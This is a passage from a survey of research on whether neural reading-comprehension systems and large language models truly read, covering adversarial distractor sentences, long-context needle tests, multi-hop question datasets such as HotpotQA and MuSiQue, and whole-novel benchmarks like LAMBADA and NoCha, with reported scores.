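Local matching alone does not easily explain why the common words lowered F1 by almost 30 points, since they were not chosen to resemble the question. The networks evidently had other weaknesses, which a search program could find with enough queries. But question words made the strings far more harmful, as we would expect if the networks relied on local matching.

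Even the false matches test only how well a network reads a single sentence, not whether it reads the whole passage. A reader can reject the Central Park sentence without looking at any other, because it is about NBC and foreign distribution, so a careful single-sentence relation extractor would pass. A network that fails is matching loosely, without checking that the details of the sentence fit the question.

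### Why choosing sentences helps

The system that Min and colleagues built around their sentence selector beat the previous best by up to 13% on SQuAD questions with misleading sentences added to the passages. Some of that gain may come from their reader, since the earlier system used a different one.

This result supports local matching as an explanation of the failures. If the networks were answering from the wrong sentence, a selector that judges sentences better should help, and it did. But the selector judges each sentence on its own, so the result also shows that a system can resist these attacks better without understanding more of the passage.

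Wider context may help too. When misleading sentences were added, two versions of a network called Mnemonic Reader scored about six points higher than the other systems. Jia and Liang suspected that this was because one of the network's layers relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, which could help it gather all the evidence for the right answer. They did not test this by removing the layer.

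### Two passages about the same events

A question can also mislead a local matcher without any added sentence, if its wording resembles the wrong part of the text. Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018) built a small test of such questions, ParallelQA, in *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*. They paired CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with Wikipedia passages on related subjects and asked annotators to write questions that required working out what an expression referred to.

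One pair concerns Malawi's 1994 election. The question asks who emerged victorious between two parties, the MCP and the UDF. The Wikipedia passage says that President Banda led the MCP and lost the election, but doesn't name the winner. The news article, written before the vote, names Bakili Muluzi of the UDF as the favourite. A reader has to recognise that both passages are about the same election and conclude that Muluzi won.

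The sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer for 79% of SQuAD questions but only 27% of ParallelQA questions. Three networks trained on SQuAD did much worse on ParallelQA.

| Network | SQuAD (F1) | ParallelQA (F1) | ParallelQA (exact match, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.3 | 42.5 | 35.3 |
| DrQA | 78.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 50.4 | 41.2 |

The most common error was answering from a wrong sentence that shared many words with the question. One question asks which state a US president came from and identifies him only as a Rhodes scholar between 1968 and 1970. The passage describes Clinton's time at Oxford in words close to the question's and gives his home state, Arkansas, elsewhere.

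These scores also rule out the simplest form of local matching, in which a program always answers from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Such a program could get at most 14 of the 51 questions exactly right. R-Net got 21, so at least seven of its correct answers came from other sentences.

The test is too small to support much more than that. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledged that some questions might need only one of the two passages. They reported no human score, and the combined passages are much longer than SQuAD's paragraphs. Some errors were failures to recognize a paraphrase within a single sentence and did not involve the wider text. For example, given a sentence about Todd Martin's victory over Pete Sampras, the networks failed to identify who "Pistol Pete" had lost to.

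### Deciding in advance what a sound reader would use

Researchers can usually think of several explanations for a wrong answer afterwards. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, therefore specified beforehand which words a sound reader should rely on. They then tested five networks from the BERT family on comparing values and working out who a pronoun refers to.

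One comparison question asks which of two films came out earlier, and the passage dates them to 2003 and 1932. A system that understands the question has to use the word "earlier", so changing it to "later" should change the answer. For the pronoun questions, the researchers edited 100 passages by hand so that the pronouns referred to a different person. One original question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt at Auschwitz, and the answer is Górecki. In the edited passage, the speaker has a nephew named Mike Wazowski, who had the aunt instead.

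| Network | Pronouns: original (F1) | Pronouns: edited (F1) | Comparison: original (F1) | Comparison: opposite word (F1) | Comparison: opposite word not seen in training (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
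| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

All but the smallest network handled the change from "earlier" to "later". They did much worse when the replacement was a word that had not appeared in the training questions. BERT-base then did little better than picking one of the two films at random, which would be right about half the time. It had apparently learned to respond to particular words rather than to compare the films.

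The pronoun results are worse, but simple local matching doesn't explain them well. In the edited passage, the name Wazowski is right next to the words about the aunt, so a program that chose the nearest name would have found it.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also built a program that picks the sentence closest to the question, then selects a name or other phrase of the right type from that sentence. The best version had an F1 of only 21.5 on the pronoun questions. BERT-small, the weakest network, scored 50.9 on the full set. So even BERT-small either used a better shortcut or combined several.

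They also tried to measure directly how much each word mattered to a network. One method, occlusion, hides a word and records how the answer's score changes. The other, integrated gradients, estimates a word's influence from how the score responds to gradual changes in the input. For comparison questions, they calculated how often a correct answer to the changed question coincided with greater measured importance for the expected words. The figure was 67% for RoBERTa-large and 16% for BERT-small with occlusion, but 34% and 86% with integrated gradients. The methods rank the two networks in opposite orders, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what the networks used. Changing the questions gives better evidence because it relies only on the networks' answers.

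### Fragile reading or no reading?

One could argue that these failures show fragile reading rather than no reading at all. The 16 systems had answered most of the original questions correctly. Their training paragraphs always contained an answer and were not designed to include near copies of the question with one detail changed, so training did little to teach the systems to check details.

Retraining can test this defence. Jia and Liang trained a BiDAF network on SQuAD with an uncorrected false match added to each training example. Its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost less than a point on normal paragraphs. But when they moved the false match to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean, the retrained network scored 39.2, against 34.3 for one without the extra training. It had mostly learned to ignore the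 last sentence and a few particular names.

The retraining result weakens the defence, although a more varied set of false matches might have taught the network more. In a general reply to the defence, Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that a system has human-level competence at a task only if it does the task correctly, relies mainly on information a competent person would find relevant, and keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that don't trouble people. Adding a sentence that lowers people's scores by three points and networks' scores by about 29 is a change of that kind. By this definition, the networks of 2017 were not competent readers, even if they sometimes read correctly.

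That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to trust a system, but it doesn't show what the system did on the original questions. A network could have used the right evidence on those questions and still chosen badly once a second candidate answer appeared. The errors were concentrated in the added sentence, which rules out random confusion, but a hasty reader would make the same mistake as a program that only matches words.

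### Evidence that shares no words with the question

Researchers can also remove the words that a question shares with the relevant sentence. A common way to test large language models on long texts is to hide one relevant sentence, the needle, in irrelevant text, the haystack. In most such tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching those words.

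In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid sentences, called needles, in text from books and asked questions that share almost no words with them. One needle mentions that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The easier question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The harder one asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish.

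Short haystacks show whether a model can make the association at all. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, so it usually had the knowledge and could apply it. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the same questions in longer texts. The team used the short texts to calculate each model's base score, and defined its effective length as the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of that score.

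| Model | Base score (%) | Score at 32,000 tokens (%) | Effective length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4 | 48.4 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 29.8 | 4,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1 | 24.5 | 2,000 |

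Ten of the first 12 models the team tested lost more than half their base score by 32,000 tokens, although their makers advertised support for at least 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% and GPT-4o scored 56.0%.

Du and colleagues found that length alone lowers accuracy, so the decline could have come from length rather than the missing words. Modarressi and colleagues checked this with questions that did repeat the needle's words, and models still answered nearly all of them correctly at 32,000 tokens. They also combined this section's two methods by adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword, which made the models considerably worse at finding the real needle.

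*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* gives a similar comparison for small models.

This 2026 study tested Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa and on a task from RULER, another long-text test, in which the model answers SQuAD questions with the relevant paragraph placed among many others. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the RULER task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. The tests differ in more than word overlap, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much the overlap helps. A method that uses the question to adjust how the model handles word positions raised the NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. The model could therefore make many of the associations it had been missing, and part of its difficulty was finding the relevant sentence.

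NoLiMa separates literal matching from association, but it doesn't test discourse-level understanding. The needle is a single sentence, and the model uses general knowledge to connect it to the question. A model could therefore get a perfect score without combining information from different sentences in the document.

### Newer models and distracting text

Models that reason in writing before they answer do better, but they still do worse on longer texts. Modarressi and colleagues later tested several on the ten needle-and-question pairs that earlier models had found hardest. OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% on short texts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. GPT-4o, which answers directly, fell to 38.5%, but o1, an earlier reasoning model, scored even lower, at 31.1%. The comparison may favor the newer models, since the pairs were chosen because older models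 found them hard.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa for texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one version, they added a second sentence that stated the linking fact, such as what a dish contains. Gemini 3 Flash cited the original needle 99.5% of the time and the second sentence 99.8% of the time. The rates were 95.1% and 98.6% for GPT-5, and 64.6% and 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's low rate for the second sentence is not necessarily a reading failure, because a model can answer without that sentence if it learned the dish's ingredients in training.

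The version in which the second sentence contradicts general knowledge is therefore more informative. A model has to rely on the text rather than on what it learned in training. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most of these questions correctly, though their citations became less reliable. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell only from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. The best recent models can evidently find a sentence in a very long text when its wording doesn't help, and combine it with a second, unexpected one, but others released at about the same time often can't.

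Models still struggle with close imitations of the right answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to search a list of about 128,000 tokens for a run of words in alphabetical order. They then planted eight runs that were correct except for one swapped pair. They report that the accuracy of frontier models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, dropped sharply as they made such tasks harder. A word list has no meaning to understand, so this tests careful checking more than reading. The models could also write no more than 16,000 tokens, which left little room to check a long list step by step.

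*Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, also became less reliable on simpler tasks as their input grew. The report comes from Chroma, a company that sells a database for retrieving text.

The instructions given to models also affect their performance. When Banerjee and colleagues told models to answer only from the text and cite the supporting lines, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, while GPT-OSS-120B did not improve. The instructions differed in several ways, so the citations may not account for the whole improvement. But the texts and questions were the same, so some of the earlier errors occurred because the models didn't use evidence they were able to use.

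## Questions written to need more than one passage

Chen and colleagues had attributed the single-sentence result partly to the questions, so one response was to write questions that a single sentence can't answer. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) did this on a large scale in *HotpotQA*. Manning co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 study. They complained that matching the question with one sentence was usually enough in SQuAD, and wanted multi-hop questions, which require a reader to combine facts from two Wikipedia articles.

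### Building HotpotQA

Crowd workers wrote the questions. In trials, workers given arbitrary sets of paragraphs could seldom think of a meaningful question that joined them, so Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find pairs of related opening paragraphs. To work out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, for example, a reader must first find out that he is Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke's date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity that links the two paragraphs.

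The collection program prompted workers to write a bridge question about three times out of four. Otherwise it showed them two entries from the same list, such as two basketball players, and prompted them to write a question comparing the two. Some comparisons were yes-or-no questions, so that answering would require both paragraphs. A reader can work out which of two bands is British from one band's paragraph, but needs both to say whether the bands come from the same country.

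Workers wrote 112,779 questions. In the standard version, a system gets ten paragraphs: the two that the worker saw and eight distractors that software picked from Wikipedia because they resembled the question. People scored an F1 of 91.4, and a network built from the best SQuAD methods scored 59.0.

One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out. According to the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, frontman Andrew Wood died days before the planned release of the band's first album, "Apple", so Wood is the bridge entity. The other paragraph is about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun, and names Wood as the lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun.

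A reader can skip the first step even here. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* describes Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone" and mentions his death, so someone who saw only that paragraph would probably answer Malfunkshun without having heard of "Apple".

### One paragraph at a time

Yang and colleagues read 100 of the development and test questions and judged that a reader could answer only 6% from one paragraph. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested this with a network that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It runs BERT on each of the ten paragraphs separately to get a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

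This network had an F1 of 67.1. The published multi-hop systems, which could combine paragraphs, scored up to 69.8.

People didn't need both paragraphs either. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4. Only one of the two paragraphs each question was written to require contained the answer, and students who weren't shown the other still scored 82.1.

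To find out why, the team sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Class | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology; the paragraphs mention several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*; only one actress in the paragraphs held such a post |
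| Redundant evidence | 26 | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding; the company had only one founder |
| Only one step to begin with | 8 | The release date of an album by the band Poison |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. A reader could answer 69% from one paragraph, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues had estimated. Their sample also included comparison questions, and they probably judged each question against its two intended paragraphs without considering whether the other eight, the distractors, offered another plausible answer. But 34% of the bridge questions needed only one paragraph regardless of the distractors.

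Because the distractors are weak, a program can answer by looking for the type of thing the question asks for. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, in the Congo, was set up to protect. A reader is supposed to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up the bonobo. But the distractors, chosen because they resemble the question, are about French-named nature reserves, islands and a village. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal species, and it says that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". A program that looks for an animal with a former name can answer without reading about the reserve.

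The network seems to have relied heavily on such cues. When the team kept only five words of each question, starting from its question word, F1 fell only from 67.1 to 52.1. The network did much worse on comparisons that really required both paragraphs, scoring close to chance.

Min and colleagues then tried to improve the distractors by choosing paragraphs that their network wrongly predicted would contain the answer. Its F1 dropped to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen the same way. The new distractors had lowered one trained network's score without making the second step of the questions depend on the first.

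### Measuring disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph network shows how much of HotpotQA a system can answer without joining facts, but the multi-hop systems with similar scores might still have joined them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test whether any given model does so.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate what they call disconnected reasoning with a question that asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A sound reader finds that the Cold War started in 1947 and uses the year to select India. A model using disconnected reasoning could instead look separately for any country that gained independence at a stated time and for any sentence about the start of the Cold War. If the passages mention only one such country, the model will find the answer and both supporting facts without comparing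 the dates.

Suppose a question has supporting facts f₁ and f₂ in a set of paragraphs C. The test runs the model twice, on C without f₁ and on C without f₂. It gives answers a₁ and a₂ with confidence s(a₁) and s(a₂). The model passes by disconnected reasoning if

argmax s(a), over a in {a₁, a₂}, is the right answer

The model never has both facts at once in this test, so it can't join them. For each question, the researchers take the lower of the model's normal score and its score on this test. They average these lower scores to estimate how much of the model's total score it could have obtained without joining facts, and attribute the rest to joining them.

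XLNet, a large language model from 2019, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what the test attributed to disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting facts from different passages. A much simpler recurrent network had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from answering more questions without connecting the facts. To check the test, the researchers applied it to a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot combine facts across paragraphs. The test correctly attributed nearly all of that version's score to disconnected reasoning.

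The 17.5 points may understate how much XLNet joined facts because, as with other input ablations, the model may still have used text it could have answered without. Trivedi and colleagues also note that their test is unfair to a model that already knows the missing fact and connects it correctly. Unfamiliarity with incomplete input probably matters less, because brief training on such input barely changed the results.

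They also proposed a harder version of the task. The model is given each question both with all the evidence and with one fact missing, and it gets no credit unless it identifies which versions contain enough evidence to answer the question. This is harder for a disconnected reasoner, which would find India with or without the Cold War sentence. When XLNet was trained to use disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 on the original task and 40.7 on the harder one.

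### Making each step depend on the last

A better solution is to write questions that prevent the shortcut. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) did this by combining existing single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. They joined two questions if the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second, then kept the pair only if it passed a filter.

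For a two-step question, let q₁ and q₂ be the parts, a₁ and a₂ their answers, and M a strong trained model. The filter requires

M(q₁, no text) ≠ a₁ and M(q₂ with a₁ hidden, C) ≠ a₂

The first condition excludes questions that the model can answer from memory. The second ensures that the model needs the result of the previous step to take the last one. In practice, the team used cut-offs for partly correct answers.

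A HotpotQA question about Kurt Vonnegut would have failed the filter. It identifies him as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and asks for the satirical novel he was best known for. Even with his name hidden, the second part has only one possible answer, because the paragraphs mention nobody else known for a satirical novel. To pass, the question would need paragraphs about several people, each known for some novel, so that the reader had to know which author it meant. The filter rejected nearly three-quarters of the candidate second parts, so combining two questions evidently doesn't produce a real two-step question most of the time.

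Trivedi and colleagues also explain why longer chains need this protection more. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes k steps with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.9, that is 81% for two steps but 66% for four. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with some probability r, however long the chain is. If r is 70%, skipping is less likely to succeed than working through two steps, but more likely to succeed than working through four.

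The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset built with handwritten rules. All scores are F1, and the models were trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset.

| Reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that sees one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
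| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The single-paragraph model's score halved, while human scores fell by only 6.5 points. Without the filter, the model scored 59.2, so the filter accounts for most of the drop. The team also kept the parts of test questions out of the training set. When they didn't, the model scored 85.1, largely by memorising answers.

The best system on MuSiQue's validation questions split each question into parts and answered them in turn. It scored 49.8 overall, with 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step ones and 28.1 on four-step ones. A success rate of 76% per step would give about 58%, 44% and 33%, which is roughly this pattern. Another network, which answered the whole question directly, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. This would be expected if it often went straight to the last step, though questions with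 different numbers of steps may also differ in other ways.

### A chain of facts and a connected text

Joining two retrieved facts requires less than understanding a discourse. One MuSiQue question asks what year Napoleon occupied a city, identified only as the place where a woman died whose daughter introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The daughter was Marie Antoinette. Her mother, Maria Theresa, died in Vienna, which Napoleon occupied in 1805. A reader needs four facts in the right order, but each fact is a relation between two things and is stated in a single paragraph. Some of the questions MuSiQue combines come from the relation-extraction questions of Levy and colleagues. A good single-sentence relation extractor could answer the Napoleon question if something passed each result on to the next step.

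That is more than Chen and colleagues found in the readers of 2016. But the paragraphs come from separate articles and don't form a text with a sequence of events or an argument. The test for disconnected reasoning treats them as an unordered set of facts. HotpotQA's larger loss under sentence shuffling is weak evidence that order matters, since shuffling also mixed the articles together. Looking up one name after another would not answer the school-exam question about Alice and the envelope. Multi-hop questions about whole novels come closer to testing whether a system understands a whole document.

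### Answering the whole but not the parts

Researchers can also ask a model for the intermediate answers. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions, checked them by hand, and tested three leading systems on them.

For one question, the model had to give the year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answered 1999. But when asked which film it was, it chose *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film among the distractors, instead of *End of Days*. It could have found 1999 by looking for a year near the band's name.

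The table shows how often each combination occurred, as a percentage of the 1,000 questions, counting only exact matches as correct.

| Whole question | First part | Second part | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
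| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The systems got at least one part wrong in 50% to 60% of the questions they answered correctly. Some of these failures came from strict scoring, which counted "1986 to 2013" as wrong if the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". When Tang and colleagues accepted near matches, the rate fell to 38% to 49%. They often found words from the second part of the question close to the answer in the text, and concluded that the systems had learned local pattern matching.

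Local matching would produce the most common mismatch, in which a system fails only the first part. Failing only the second part is harder to explain this way, because the second part has the same answer as the whole question and explicitly names the bridge entity. The systems were trained on long two-step questions, so they may have handled short ones poorly. A mismatch therefore gives reason to doubt that the model followed the intended steps, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

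*Cofca* (2024) applied the same sorting to five large language models and also found correct final answers with wrong intermediate ones.

The opposite mismatch, with both parts of a question right and the whole wrong, was rare in these systems but is common in language models that answer from memory. Press and colleagues named it the compositionality gap, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as persistent. It is better evidence of a failure to join facts, because the model has answered both parts correctly.

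### Answering at once and reasoning first

Language models' results differ greatly depending on whether they answer immediately or reason in writing first. To answer immediately, a model has to identify the bridge entity and use it inside the network before it produces a word. If it reasons in writing, it can write down the entity's name and then read that text as part of its input, which turns a two-step question into two one-step questions.

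Answering immediately is difficult even when the text is very short. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. In seven short sentences, the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. When the text stated the year directly, every model was at least 99% accurate. When the answer required combining two sentences, most stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. These models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't set a limit for the best ones.

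Much larger models show a similar difference when they have to recall the facts. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions with four options each. One asks which party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, and N is 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

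When they answered immediately, GPT-5.4 got 49% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55%. When they reasoned in writing first, they got 71% and 73%. Models answering immediately averaged only about 60% even on questions where they had got all four parts right separately. Reasoning added 22 points on those questions and almost nothing on questions where the models had got three of the parts wrong. Written reasoning evidently helps models combine facts they know but does not supply missing ones. It may also help with the arithmetic that every question includes.

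When models answer correctly without writing out their reasoning, some of that success comes from shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when there are no direct associations between the question and the final answer.

A model can also fail because it overlooks one of the facts it needs, even when all of them are in the text. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) put the two documents needed to answer a MuSiQue question among 16 others. Ministral-8B got 29.7% right when both were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each place, it got 21.5%, close to the lower figure. When both documents were in the same part of the text, the distance between them made little difference.

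Zhang and colleagues then told the models which two documents contained the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when the documents were near the end. Many of the models' failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, although the hint also made combining the evidence easier by narrowing 18 documents to two. Models that reasoned in writing did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two they needed.

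### Sound steps that do not answer the question

When a system writes out its reasoning, researchers can see where it goes wrong. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (September 2026), Chu, Damm and colleagues examined this with questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They first discarded questions whose paragraphs did not clearly support a single reference answer, which removed a third of their sample. Some errors in earlier studies may therefore have come from faulty questions.

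Three models answered the remaining 866 questions and wrote out their reasoning step by step. Human annotators judged whether each step was supported by the paragraphs and earlier steps, and whether the reasoning as a whole addressed the question and led to the model's answer. The study calls the first criterion local soundness and the second global sufficiency. "Global" refers to the whole chain of reasoning, not the whole document.

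One question asks which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first but still answered *Please Give*, so the error came after it had found and combined the facts.

Of the 2,598 responses, 145 had sound reasoning steps that did not answer the question or did not lead to the answer given. In 69 of them, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model gave a different one, as with *Please Give*. In 51, the reasoning addressed something other than the question, and in 25 it stopped too early. The table gives percentages of responses.

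| Model | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: all steps sound | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: all steps sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 94.9 | 94.6 | 65.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 88.9 | 55.3 | 43.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 87.4 | 80.8 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Unsound steps were a bigger problem than sound steps that led to an insufficient answer. They occurred in 539 responses, and the table shows how common they were on MuSiQue. All three models did far better on HotpotQA, which fits the evidence that its questions are easier to answer without the full chain.

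At least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers, or 9%, came with reasoning that contained an unsupported step or failed to establish the answer. That is much lower than the 38% to 60% of correct answers for which Tang and colleagues found a failed part, but the measures differ. Chu and colleagues judged reasoning that the models wrote for the question itself, and that reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

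Training can improve accuracy while also increasing the share of responses with sound steps but an insufficient chain. When Chu and colleagues trained the models on correct worked solutions, average accuracy rose from 80% to 88%, but the share of these responses rose from 5.4% to 10.7%, and reached about 26% on MuSiQue. They then trained the models to change a step when the evidence changed, the reasoning when the question changed, and the answer when the reasoning changed. This raised accuracy to 92.8% and lowered the share to 6.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses from the trained models.

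## Tests that need a whole document

Researchers have mostly used fiction to test whether models can follow one connected text, and not just join facts from separate articles. What a character does late in a story can depend on an event many pages earlier.

### Guessing the last word of a passage

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Other researchers later gave this test to the Gated-Attention Reader. In one passage, a couple talk about how scared they were of losing a baby they hadn't planned. The final sentence begins "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", and the missing word is "miscarriage". Someone who saw only that sentence could think of hundreds of endings.

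The passages come from a collection of 5,325 unpublished novels. The team first dropped every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Two people, one after the other, then tried to guess the word from the whole passage. If both succeeded, up to ten others tried to guess it from the last sentence alone, with three guesses each, and the team kept the passage only if they all failed. About one passage in 25 remained. The finished test has 10,022 passages, averaging 75 tokens each.

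The five language models that Paperno and colleagues tested each got at most 0.1% right. An LSTM scored 0%, although it correctly predicted the last word of 21.9% of ordinary passages from the same novels. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%. These results exaggerate the models' weakness, because the first filter had removed the passages that similar models found easy. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that standard language models were bound to fail after this filtering.

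In 2017 Zewei Chu and colleagues raised the best score on LAMBADA from 7.3% to 49% by treating it as a reading comprehension task, in which the program only had to choose a word from the passage. Researchers then used both formats, and *Universal Transformers* (2018) lists them as separate settings. Language models later did well without being limited to words in the passage. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 76% in 2020, and 86% when it was first given a few examples that presented the task as filling in a blank.

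A program can get many of these answers by copying a word from the passage. More than 80% of the passages already contain the missing word, compared with fewer than 15% of the passages that people saw during selection. Nearly half of the missing words are names, and all of those names occur earlier in the passage. In one example, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery speak in turn, and the reader has to say who speaks next. The answer is Gabriel, but a reader who assumes that nobody speaks twice in a row still has to choose between Gabriel and Heather. Two people guessing at random between those names would both be right a quarter of the time, so some passages probably passed selection through lucky guesses.

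GPT-3 must have worked out at least some of the missing words without copying them. About 16% of the passages contain no form of the missing word, so a program that only copied could score at most about 84%. In one of these passages, the missing word is "coffee," and the narrator eats toast and fruit under a tree with cold water that almost makes up for the lack of it.

LAMBADA gives good evidence that language models use more than one sentence. But its passages are only about as long as a short paragraph, so a model could master the test and still be unable to follow a book.

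### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on whole novels with a benchmark called NoCha. Twenty-three people who had recently read novels wrote pairs of claims about the same point in a story, one true and one false. The 1,001 pairs cover 67 books averaging about 127,000 tokens. The model receives the full book with one claim and has to judge whether the claim is true.

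An example on the NoCha website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, the character Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key opens, and in the false claim she can. The "key" is actually a cure for a poison, so it doesn't open a portal. A reader who knows this can judge both claims, but one who looks only at the scene where Nusis studies the key may not understand why she fails.

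Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models of the time were unlikely to have been trained on them or on summaries of them. The books are also fiction, so general knowledge doesn't reveal what happens in them.

Scoring the claims in pairs limits the credit a model can get by guessing, because it must judge both claims correctly. A model that calls everything true would get half the claims right but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Claude 3 Opus judged 82% of the true claims and 65% of the false ones correctly, but only 49% of the pairs. In one pair about a murder mystery, a model identified the narrator's early hints about how the first victim dies when it checked the true claim, but answered that there were no such hints when it checked the false one. Scoring each claim separately would have given the model credit for one of these two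 contradictory answers.

GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of pairs right, and none of the open-weight models did better than chance. Other people who had read the books agreed with 97.4% of 152 labels for single claims, so the human score for pairs would be about 95% if the errors were independent.

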